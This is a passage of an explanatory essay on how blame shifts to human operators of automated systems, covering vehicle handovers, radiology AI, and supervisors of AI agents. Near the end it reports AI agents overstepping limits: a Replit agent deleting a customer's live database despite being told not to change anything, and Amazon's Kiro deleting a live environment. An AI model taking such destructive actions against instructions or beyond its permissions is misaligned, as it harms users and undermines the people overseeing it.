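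In some versions, participants imagined themselves as the human team member and still took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI, despite the usual tendency to protect oneself. The researchers found that participants' view of the AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose, explained the effect, while doubts about whether it had a mind did not.

Here the human's rating rose, whereas in Awad's first study it stayed the same and the machine's fell. The difference may be due to what participants knew. Awad told them that both drivers had erred, but the bank story didn't say who was at fault, so participants had to guess and may have relied more on assumptions about who is normally in charge. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their four studies (publish their hypotheses and analyses in advance), but the effect appeared in all of them, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

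In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) also found that people blamed the human more. When they swapped the roles of a human and an AI in a chain of events that ended in harm, people judged the human to be more of a cause and more to blame than the AI.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible overseers themselves feel. They had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each one, a sound signalled a handover, and ten seconds later the participant saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose. An AI system either left all six available or greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

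Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and understood it less well. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Apparently even a small choice was enough to make people feel responsible, if it seemed real. Restricting the options improved decisions only when it left a single action, so the design that produced the best results also left participants feeling least responsible.

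These participants rated themselves, so the experiment does not show how much an outsider would blame them. Taken with the vignettes, though, it suggests a mismatch, because a person with one button to press feels less responsible, while observers who read about a driver with little chance of taking over do not blame the driver less. Researchers could test this by presenting the drone crash to a second group of people and comparing their ratings with the overseers' own.

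### What the ratings can and cannot establish

Jurors hear days of evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and argue with each other before deciding, whereas participants in vignette studies read a few sentences, know that nobody was hurt, and answer alone. Awad and colleagues note that research on hypothetical stories is mixed, but the largest gaps between hypothetical and real answers appear when people predict their own behaviour rather than judge others. That gives some reason to trust the ratings on who is blamed more, but not on how much more.

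Juries in many American states also have to divide fault into percentages that add up to 100, which study participants usually do not. Converting the participants' ratings into shares is only a rough guide, but it would give the human backup in Awad's first study 73/(73 + 57), or 56 per cent, and the human in the representative sample about 51 per cent. The *Benavides* jury assigned the driver 67 per cent, but he had been speeding and reaching for his phone, so the higher figure is not evidence of bias.

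Of the three claims about moral crumple zones, the experiments give most support to the claim that the machine and its maker escape blame. People blame a machine less for the same error when a human was there to correct it, and a manual mode lowers the manufacturer's liability. This is less troubling if only the car benefits, because a car cannot deserve blame in the way a person can. But Awad's ratings combine the car with the company that made it, and participants treated the two much alike, so the company probably receives less blame too.

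The evidence for excess blame is more limited. In Awad's double-error stories, the human and the machine both made mistakes while driving, and the human got more blame for a comparable mistake. That fits the comparative meaning of excess, but the gap nearly vanished in the representative sample. The bank experiments may be a better test because they hold the human's conduct constant and change only the teammate. But they cannot show which rating is fair. Participants might be blaming the human too much when the teammate is an AI, or too little when the teammate is a colleague who could equally well have made the mistake.

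Studies have mostly not tested whether people wrongly blame drivers who could not have prevented a crash. In Awad's study, the backup drivers could have saved the pedestrian, and participants in the takeover study probably believed that an attentive driver could have coped. To test wrongful blame directly, researchers could tell participants that the driver was alert, that the warning came half a second before impact, and that no driver could have responded in time.

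Awad's second study includes people with no control at all, the passengers of a fully automated car that killed someone, and they received about 30 points. These points look like wrongful blame, though the 2018 preprint suggests that people may see passengers as accepting some responsibility by getting into the car. Some participants may also be reluctant to give anyone in a fatal crash a zero, since the maker of an ordinary car got 36 points when its human driver failed to swerve.

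## Does variable autonomy shift responsibility by design?

Elish argues that operators end up with the blame partly because of how people build and regulate automated systems, and not only because of how reporters describe accidents. Applied to variable autonomy, her claim becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Automated systems hand over the situations they cannot handle.
2. People are least able to cope just after a handover.
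3. Blame follows whoever is nominally in control.
4. So people take the blame for failures that began in the machine.

If this is right, engineers, lawyers and investigators could produce the result without intending it, by following the reasonable rule that whoever is driving is responsible for the driving. Each premise is true in some cases but not all.

### Which situations do systems hand over?

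The first premise fits the autopilot on Flight 447, which disconnected when it lost reliable airspeed readings, and the Xiaomi SU7, whose system warned the driver shortly before the car reached the roadworks. But some systems fail without handing over control. The Tesla in Gardena ran a red light with Autopilot still on, and Uber's software kept control in Tempe until the operator turned the wheel.

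Cars also hand back control for reasons that have little to do with road difficulty. One driver interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of how people understand semi-autonomous cars, said the car had never handed over control without a reason, but would do so if the driver was not paying attention, and then "you could theoretically drive off a cliff". The researchers point out that a driver relying on the automation may not have noticed an approaching bend. A system that switches off when the driver is inattentive hands control to the drivers least ready to take it, which is worse than the first premise claims.

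The human can also start a handover. A driver who sees roadworks ahead and takes the wheel has chosen the moment, knows the reason and is already looking at the road, so the second premise hardly applies. The conclusion hardly applies either, because the machine has not yet failed.

Other takeovers start with the human only in a technical sense. Drivers in the same study described losing the automation by barely touching the brake pedal, or by flinching and grabbing the wheel. They did not decide to take over and may not know that they have. The accidental overrides in NHTSA's review of Tesla crashes were similar. In the car's data, such a crash begins with the driver's own action, so an investigator who asks only who ended the automation will misunderstand what happened.

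### How far the other premises hold

The simulator studies support the second premise when the handover is sudden, but less so when drivers have plenty of warning or recent practice. "Least able" compares the driver with an alert driver, not with the machine, which may be unable to handle the situation at all.

The third premise holds best in criminal law, where prosecutors pursued Vasquez and Riad but not the companies. It also fits the early days after an accident. Elish quotes the Tempe police chief, who told a newspaper soon after the crash that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that charges against the backup driver remained possible.

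Over a longer period, the premise that blame stays with the human operator is often false. The French appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France, blame for the 737 MAX crashes moved to Boeing within months, and the *Benavides* jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* cites an analysis of social media comments on automated vehicle crashes, in which commenters blamed the driving systems and the publicity for the vehicles as well as the drivers.

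Vasquez was blamed because she had a duty to watch, as any Level 2 driver does, not because she had formal control. Uber's software was driving almost until the impact, so "nominally in control" is also not quite the right description.

The argument is strongest at Level 3, where the takeover request moves responsibility to the driver along with control. But none of the crashes described so far involved a Level 3 car, so they don't show how a court or the public would treat the driver of one.

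### A hundred handovers

An example with invented figures shows how a design can make driving safer and still shift blame. Suppose a system meets 100 hazards, would crash in all of them, and so hands control to the driver each time. The driver, who has just received control, crashes in 40, while an alert driver who had been driving all along would crash in 20.

Handing control to the driver has prevented 60 crashes, so it is far better than leaving the machine in charge. But if investigators attribute each of the 40 crashes that still happened to whoever was driving at the time, all 40 count as human failures, including the 20 that happened only because the driver had just taken over.

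Nobody can tell which 20 of the 40 crashes the handover caused. If every hazard that would make an alert driver crash would also make one who has just taken over crash, there is an even chance that the handover caused any given driver's crash. This matters because civil courts usually decide by what is more likely than not. Had there been 39 crashes, the handover would have caused 19 of them, or 49 per cent, and no driver could have shown from these figures alone that it probably caused theirs. Had there been 41, it would have caused 21, or 51 per cent, and every driver could have shown this, including the 20 who would have crashed anyway.

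The 100 hazards are also harder than usual, because the machine handles the easier ones itself. Suppose it also handles 900 ordinary hazards and crashes in 9 of them, where a human driver would have crashed in 45.

| Who deals with the hazards | Crashes in 900 ordinary hazards | Crashes in 100 hard hazards | Total | Crashes put down to drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver deals with all of them | 45 | 20 | 65 | 65 |
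| The machine deals with all of them | 9 | 100 | 109 | 0 |
| The machine hands over the hard ones | 9 | 40 | 49 | 40 |

In the shared design, the machine crashes in 1 per cent of the hazards it deals with and the drivers in 40 per cent. The two rates are not comparable, because the machine hands the hard hazards to the drivers, and it would have crashed in every one of those. A company could truthfully publish both rates without explaining this, and a reader would probably conclude that people are forty times more dangerous than the machine.

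Whether the design has shifted blame onto drivers depends on what it is compared with. Drivers now have 40 crashes to answer for. They would have had none if the machine had dealt with everything, and 65 if they had driven themselves. So automation with handovers can reduce the number of people who face blame compared with manual driving, while raising the human share of crashes from none to 82 per cent compared with a machine that never hands over. Elish's argument is about that share, and about how little control those 40 drivers had compared with drivers who had been at the wheel throughout.

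The 20 extra crashes are also hard to separate from the benefit, because keeping drivers alert enough to avoid them would mean having them drive the whole way, which would add 36 crashes in the ordinary hazards. A designer could reasonably accept the 20 to avoid the 36. But that doesn't entitle the designer to blame the 20 on the drivers' carelessness, since the designer knew roughly how many would occur and the drivers could not have known when. If a longer warning or a clearer signal would have prevented some of them with few drawbacks, the designer is also at fault.

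The shift in the example comes from how crashes are counted, and they could be counted differently. Under NHTSA's 30-second reporting rule, for example, most or all of the 40 would count as crashes involving automation. This would not establish who was at fault, but it would at least keep the automation's involvement on record.

A machine's behavior can also contribute to human error when no one hands over control. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published reports of accidents involving its self-driving test cars and attributed all but one to human drivers. Elish noticed that a surprising number were rear-end collisions. She suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected, in which case those drivers were blamed for a misunderstanding that the cars' behavior helped cause. She has no data on how the cars drove.

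### Does anyone intend it?

"By design" can mean that a result follows from how something works, or that somebody intended it. Elish allows for both when she writes that an operator may come to bear the responsibility "accidentally or intentionally". An account of how the parts fit together is enough to show the first, but showing intent requires evidence of what people knew and aimed at.

Her best example of something close to intent is a feature Tesla proposed in 2015, which would have required the driver to approve each automatic lane change by operating the turn signal. Elon Musk said around then that drivers using Autosteer were not "abdicating responsibility". The approval keeps the driver formally in charge of a decision the car has prepared, but it also gives the driver a reason to check the next lane, which improves safety if the driver does check. A company that cared only about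 safety might have designed the same feature, so it is poor evidence of a plan to shift blame.

Much of the structure that assigns responsibility probably arises without any plan. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms that work with human rescuers, describes how choices made for one purpose become fixed rules about who is responsible. Developers decide which alerts an operator will see. The organisation then writes its procedures and training around those alerts. Later reviewers treat the procedures as a description of what the operator ought to have done, and by then few people remember that the operator's role began as a decision about an interface.

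Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reach a similar conclusion from research on industrial disasters, some of which happened even though every component worked as specified. They also argue that much current work on AI safety ends up "laundering responsibility" to front-line developers and users, and they list interpretability and monitoring after release among the methods that push control of risk down to operators. That seems too harsh on interpretability, since operators are worse off if they can't understand a system. The criticism is fairer when applied to organisations that provide a monitoring screen and then treat the risk as somebody else's responsibility.

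The distinction between structure and intent matters less once a company knows what its design does. A manufacturer that has never studied its handovers may be careless, but one that has seen the equivalent of the 20 extra crashes in its own data and leaves the design alone because drivers are blamed is making a choice, even if it never wrote the plan down. Alternatives exist. According to Elish, Google's self-driving programme decided it could not reasonably solve the problem of having the car drive until something difficult happened, and changed its focus.

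### The case for variable autonomy

Other researchers see changes of control as a way to keep people responsible in the right sense. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) agree with the critics that a human's mere presence does not amount to control. A fixed level of autonomy does not help much either. Requiring a human decision at every step is slow, asking a human only to supervise leads to too much or too little trust, and removing the human leaves nobody to step in when conditions change.

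Methnani and colleagues propose systems whose level of autonomy people can adjust during operation, anywhere from full automation to full human control. Designers have to decide which functions can change hands, who may start a change, and under what conditions. In some systems only the human can start a change, while in others the machine can too, which engineers call mixed initiative. Designers also have to record who is responsible for each task, so that after a failure an investigator can trace the decision to a person who had that role. Methnani and colleagues conclude that variable autonomy gives people meaningful human control and meets its tracking and tracing conditions.

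Their worked example is the Apple Card, a credit card for which Goldman Sachs supplied the lending system. Customers complained that the system gave men much higher credit limits than their wives, and staff answered that an algorithm had made the decision. At the time, customers had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints. Under variable autonomy, a member of staff with a defined role could have taken over the case from the algorithm, looked at the reasons and given the customer an answer.

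This is a convincing use of the idea, but an easy one. A person reviewing a credit limit can take an afternoon over it, ask a colleague and reverse the decision the following week. Methnani and colleagues recognise that emergencies are different, and the conditions they set for a successful transfer are demanding. Three matter most for blame:

- **Time.** In high-risk situations, they warn, assuming that a person can take over immediately may lead to "severe miscoordination and ultimate system failure". The system has to allow for a person who does not respond.
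- **Information.** The person needs the right amount of information, at the right moment, in a form they can understand at once.
- **Choice.** The person must be capable, available and authorised to make the decision, and there must be something useful they can do.

It is easy to overlook whether a person is available to take control. According to the study of autonomous ambulances, the crew may have to treat a patient while also supervising the vehicle. A paramedic who is resuscitating a patient has authority over the ambulance in name only, however good the warning is. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, even two options were enough to make people feel responsible, but feeling that they had a choice does not show that either option would have worked.

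The two best-documented cases meet these conditions only in part.

| Condition | Tempe | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.2 seconds after the alert, but an estimated 2 to 4 seconds for an operator already watching the road | Just under a minute before the plane left its safe range |
| Information | No earlier warning from the system, but the pedestrian was visible through the windscreen | No message that the speeds disagreed, and some misleading indications, but a correct stall warning lasting 54 seconds |
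| Choice | Free to brake or steer at any moment | Full authority over a plane that obeyed the controls, but no say in when to take over and no practice at that height |

Judged as a handover started by the machine, the Tempe crash fails the conditions for a transfer on time and information. If Vasquez could have taken control only through such a handover, blaming her would clearly have been wrong. But she could also start a takeover herself, so her case depends on whether it was fair to rely on her to keep watching, which those conditions do not settle.

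The crew of Flight 447 had far more time to take over than the drivers in any of the car crashes, but the flight still ended in disaster, mainly because the crew did not understand what had happened. This counts against the common assumption that a longer warning is enough.

Variable autonomy makes meaningful control possible but does not guarantee it, so Methnani and colleagues' word "ensuring" is too strong. Writing down everyone's role could even make a moral crumple zone worse. If the document requires the driver to take over within one second, an investigator can clearly trace the crash to the driver, even though no driver could have reacted that fast. Longo points out more generally that operators may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical conditions for interrupting or disagreeing with a system. The tracing condition is meant to exclude such roles, but it does so only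 if somebody checks what people can actually do.

Methnani and colleagues argue from concepts and leave quantitative analysis to later work, but Verhagen (2024) has proposed a method for measuring traceability in teams of firefighters and robots that share tasks through variable autonomy. It draws on people's responses during and after simulated missions, then uses interviews to explain the results. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable autonomy through responsible robotics*, offer guidelines for designing these systems responsibly. They also treat responsibility as something designers have to work for.

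Some designs also move control from the person to the machine. Methnani and colleagues suggest that a system should be able to start a transfer when the human is unresponsive or under extreme stress. The project behind Longo's report is developing swarms that do more when the operator is overloaded. They might estimate the operator's mental state from brain activity. This counters the second premise, because the person would receive less control when least able to use it. But it might also leave operators unsure which tasks are currently theirs, and that confusion has contributed to crashes in much simpler systems.

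### When nobody seems to be responsible

Philosophers who write about responsibility gaps worry that nobody will have had enough control to be responsible, which looks like the opposite of Elish's worry.

Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the usual principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. On his account, the manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator through the operating manual, which lets the operator predict what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. For example, someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

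A machine that continues to learn after its sale upsets this arrangement. Its behaviour depends on what it has learned since then, so the manufacturer cannot predict it, and no manual can describe it well enough for the operator to predict it either. Matthias concludes that holding either of them responsible would be unjust. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or find a way to deal with harms for which no one is responsible.

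Matthias's account of the manual also helps to explain moral crumple zones in machines that do not learn. By his standard, a manual transfers responsibility fairly only if it lets the operator predict the machine. Tesla warned drivers that cruise control could cancel at any time "for unforeseen reasons", which left them responsible for acting but unable to predict when they would need to. By Matthias's standard, the warning passes on responsibility without control. It gives drivers a good reason to keep watching, but it cannot make a sudden failure any more manageable.

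Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four:

| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to others what they did and why |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain and justify decisions to the public |
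| Active responsibility | People who know about their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it |

Besides learning machines, large organisations can also produce responsibility gaps, when many people each make a small contribution and none of them could foresee the result. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the traditional concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

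People still blame someone when there is a gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's concern that a harm without a culprit may feed the desire for a scapegoat. The operator is an easy choice because he or she is identifiable, was present, had a written duty, and usually did or failed to do something that anyone can understand without knowing how the software works. The engineers made their decisions years earlier, in meetings. So people can assign more blame for an accident than anyone deserves. The two theories are compatible because one concerns who deserves blame and the other concerns who receives it.

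Blaming the operator gives people less reason to ask whether the system needed changing, and gives those who could change it less motivation to do so. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, blaming the wrong person to fill the culpability gap can widen the gap in active responsibility.

Not every moral crumple zone can be explained as a responsibility gap that somebody has filled, though. In each of the main cases here, somebody was responsible for the harm, and in Tempe several parties could be held responsible. Blaming the operator in such a case draws attention away from other people who also deserve blame. This problem is easier to address than a true gap, because the remedy is to look for those other people, which doesn't require first solving a philosophical problem about machines.

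When no one is to blame, society can share the cost instead. Matthias mentions a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the 20-minute signal delay. Nobody would hold the technician responsible, and the public bears the loss. Insurance and compensation funds can spread the cost of injuries in the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that payment alone does not encourage anyone to prevent the next accident, which is one of the purposes of blame.

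### Does the idea excuse careless operators?

That purpose also supports an objection to the idea of a moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who design and operate a system have less incentive to be attentive, skilful and safe if they can escape blame. Their argument is mainly about responsibility gaps, but it applies just as well to operators who can call themselves victims of the system. A safety driver who expects sympathy may feel freer to pick up a phone. In the simulator, drivers looked at the road more once looking away had consequences, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

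Elish would reply that she excuses nobody. She accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes, and writes that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines cannot be accountable in the same way. She objects that "human error" nearly always refers to the operator's error rather than the designer's. One can believe both that Vasquez was seriously at fault and that Uber should have faced trial.

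The argument from incentives also has limits. Blame can encourage a driver to put the phone away, but it cannot make anyone react in half a second. Punishing people for failing at an impossible task does not prevent the failure, though it might discourage them from taking the job. And if blame makes people more careful, it should do so for managers and designers too. In the example with 100 hazards, 20 drivers crashed only because they had just taken over. Assuming they were doing their best, blame would not have prevented those crashes, but a designer could have reduced their number.

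The objection is stronger against the way people use the concept. A vivid name can make a case look settled before anyone has the facts. Elish relied on the NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018 when she wrote about Tempe. She mentioned that Vasquez might have been looking at the system's touchscreen, noted concerns about a phone or streaming, and thought it reasonable to question the safety driver's role itself. The final report, which detailed how long Vasquez had looked down, came out after her article. Her general point still holds, but the case illustrates it less well than it must have seemed to when she wrote.

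Kroll and colleagues go further than Elish and say that investigators should generally assume that operators acted in good faith and made the best judgements they could with the information they had. This is a sensible starting point because it directs attention to causes that an organisation can change. In Tempe, an investigator who assumed the opposite would have had no reason to ask why nobody at Uber was watching the recordings. But the assumption of good faith can only be a starting point, because holding to it in Tempe would have meant overlooking the operator's phone.

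## Are remote operators, clinicians and supervisors of AI agents blamed in the same way?

The people blamed in the crashes above were nearly all inside the vehicle. Many others now work with automated systems from a desk, in one of two jobs that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call handover and error detection. In handover, a person takes over a task that the system cannot finish, as a driver does. In error detection, a person signs off on what the system proposes, such as a diagnosis or a change to a computer program.

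| | Taking over | Signing off |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Often seconds | Usually minutes or more, unless the workload is heavy |
| Information | The person may not know what has just happened | The person sees a finished answer, but often not the evidence behind it |
| Formal authority | Can steer or brake | Can refuse |
| Typical mistake | Acting too late | Agreeing too easily |

People who sign off on an automated system's output have formal authority over the result, much as drivers do in the vehicle cases, and a signature is even clearer evidence of that authority than a brake pedal. But they usually have more time. A radiologist can look at a scan again, so can seldom claim to have had no time to react, which is a driver's strongest excuse after a sudden handover.

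### Remote assistants of driverless taxis

Companies that run driverless taxis employ remote assistants to help cars that get stuck. When a Waymo taxi cannot interpret a situation, such as cones across its lane, it sends a question to an assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a route. The car still steers and brakes itself, and it can reject the suggestion. It can usually stop and wait for the answer, so the assistant does not face the half-second handovers of the Level 2 crashes. Staff who drove the car themselves over a video link would face that problem again, because the link adds a delay.

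A remote assistant can still cause harm with a wrong answer. In January 2024, a Waymo taxi in San Francisco went through a red light after a remote worker mistakenly told it to proceed, and a moped rider coming through the junction fell. Waymo attributed the error to the worker's instruction, which is how a moral crumple zone might begin. But the worker remained anonymous, and no remote assistant appears to have been charged, sued or publicly named over a crash. Judging whether the worker was careless would require knowing what the car had shown them and how many other cars they were helping.

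Cruise took the blame for the best-known driverless taxi accident, in which one of its taxis dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco in October 2023. California suspended the company's driverless permits, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company later paid a fine for giving federal regulators a false report. The taxi had no driver to blame, but attention would probably have turned to Cruise anyway because it concealed details of the accident.

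### Radiologists who reject a correct warning

The best evidence about signing off comes from radiology, where AI tools mark scans that may be abnormal. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University published a mock-jury experiment with 1,334 members of the public. Each read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

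| What participants were told about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the same abnormality in every version. Rejecting a correct AI finding raised the share of participants siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 for the cancer. When the AI had missed the abnormality too, the share did not differ significantly from the version without AI.

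Bernstein calls the extra blame an "AI penalty", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Some of it is reasonable, because a radiologist who has seen a warning has time to look again and a reason to do so that a colleague without AI lacks. The experiment cannot show whether the software's maker or the hospital escaped blame, because participants judged only the radiologist.

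Bernstein suspects that people treat AI as nearly infallible, which would explain why the error rates helped the defence. But an alarm that is right half the time is still a serious warning when the possible problem is a brain bleed. The 24-point drop in that case looks generous to the radiologist, and it may have come more from a general reminder that AI makes mistakes than from reasoning about this particular alarm.

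In a later study by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without AI. The mistake and the brain damage were the same in both cases, but the earlier reading suggests that the radiologist took more care.

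A hospital can therefore change how much blame its radiologists receive by changing the order in which they see the scan and the AI's result. The experiment does not show that reading a scan twice would protect patients. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the penalty gives radiologists a reason to go along with the AI even when they doubt it, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests.

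Agreeing with an AI seems to protect doctors in some situations. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

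The 1,202 American participants gave an average rating of 5.45 to a doctor who chose the standard dose with the AI's support and 5.03 to one who chose it against the AI's advice. For the nonstandard dose, the average ratings were 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 against its advice. The AI's support raised the rating by about 0.4 points in both cases.

German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers also asked 248 German doctors. The AI's support made a clear difference to the doctors only for the nonstandard dose, and to 1,358 other Germans only for the standard dose. The effect is less uniform than the American figures suggest. Every group rated even the least popular decision above the middle of the scale.

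All of this evidence is hypothetical. Penn State notes that most malpractice suits settle out of court, and those that reach trial take years. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of radiologists thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

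### Why people approve wrong answers

A person who signs off an AI's work has to notice when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how well people do this using seven reasoning puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

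People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

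Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have chosen the obvious wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure. If the whole fall came from the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, its wrong answers lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points (14.3 divided by 0.528).

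In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They got fewer puzzles right, but followed wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72 and 75 per cent). Extra time can save a driver after a handover, but it seems to help much less when people have a plausible answer and feel no need to check it. In a third experiment, people followed wrong answers less often when they were paid for correct answers and given feedback after each puzzle, but they still did so.

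These participants were not professionals and had not been asked to supervise the chatbot. A trained reviewer might do much better on familiar work. Some participants rejected the wrong answers, so the results are not an excuse for everyone who approves one. But they are a good reason for employers to test reviewers before treating their approval as a safeguard.

### Who answers for an AI agent?

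An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as writing code and then running it. A person may approve each step, or let the agent run and watch for trouble. Watching is closer to a driver's job, and an essay published by AIhub argues that agents act faster than people can intercept them.

Companies have already blamed employees after an agent contributed to an accident. In December 2025, Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a live system. According to press reports, the agent deleted and rebuilt the system's environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon called this user error, because an engineer had given the agent wider access than intended.

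In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted technical advice on an internal forum. An engineer followed it, which exposed company and user data inside the company for about two hours. A Meta spokesperson said the engineer could have prevented this by knowing better or making other checks.

Both statements resemble a moral crumple zone. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so it has a commercial reason to protect the product's reputation. But neither company named the engineer, and no punishment became public. Amazon's explanation is partly right, because an agent can only delete what somebody has allowed it to delete. The term "user error" does not specify whether the engineer or the people who designed the company's permissions made the more serious mistake.

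In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, which makes software for building apps, deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

The most serious documented penalties for individuals have been given to lawyers who relied on chatbots, which are simpler than agents. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case because one had added citations invented by ChatGPT to court filings and the other two had not checked them. The judge did not sanction their firm. The lawyers were not wrongly blamed, since looking up a citation takes a few minutes.

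Some organisations now decide in advance who will answer for an AI's work. After the Kiro incident, Amazon required a colleague's review before engineers could get access to live systems. The Linux kernel project forbids AI agents to sign off on code. The person who submits the code must review it, sign off on it and take full responsibility.

Some management advice also makes individuals accountable for AI decisions. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes an article by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group that tells companies to "Name a human accountable for every decision". The article also recommends governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that uses it, but as the blog points out, naming a person is much easier.

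As with a handover, naming a person helps only if that person has the time, information and freedom to act. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the reviewer catches one harmful action in five, roughly the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers. The reviewer then approves 80 harmful actions, each recorded under the reviewer's name. An investigator who examines only one of them will find an employee's mistake, although all 80 together show that the check seldom works.

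### Explaining decisions made by a machine

Some workers have to defend an AI's decisions without being able to change them. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The clinicians could overrule their AI tools and remained responsible for the decision. The bank employees had much less power and had to explain automated loan approvals and refusals to customers.

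One of them said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another recalled being able only to apologise when one of two customers in very similar situations got a loan and the other did not. Branch managers sometimes knew that a bankruptcy had followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but had few ways to enter that information into the system. The researchers call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry", which closely resembles the double bind that Woods described.

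Workers in the management group could go against the system's recommendation but had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the team. This is a milder form of the penalty that radiologists face, and it applies before anyone knows whether the worker is right.

The interviews are good evidence that this position exists, but a sample of 16 people is too small to show how common it is. Each kind of role also appears in only one sector, so the differences between roles may partly reflect differences between sectors such as banking and medicine. An awkward conversation with a customer is also very different from being blamed for a death. The bank employees answered for the decisions by explaining them, and customers may well have understood that the computer had made them.

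SmarterArticles also mentions a conceptual framework in the journal *Digital Society* that describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of an agent's work. One model may draft a plan, another may look up data and a tool may act on the result, so a person who approves the last step may never have seen where an error began. This prediction is plausible, but a conceptual framework is not evidence that it happens.

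### Military operators

Devitt (2022) predicts that AI will turn military operators into moral crumple zones. She considers systems that combine images and other data to identify targets. In battle, operators may have no realistic way to check the system's assessment and may feel strong pressure to accept it. If civilians die, she argues, society will probably punish the operator, while those who built and deployed the system face little accountability.

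Devitt holds that blame requires freedom to decide as well as the usual conditions of knowledge and control. On this view, it would be wrong to blame operators for civilian deaths they could not have foreseen. Devitt thinks they may also suffer moral injury, lasting distress from taking part in something that violates their own moral beliefs.

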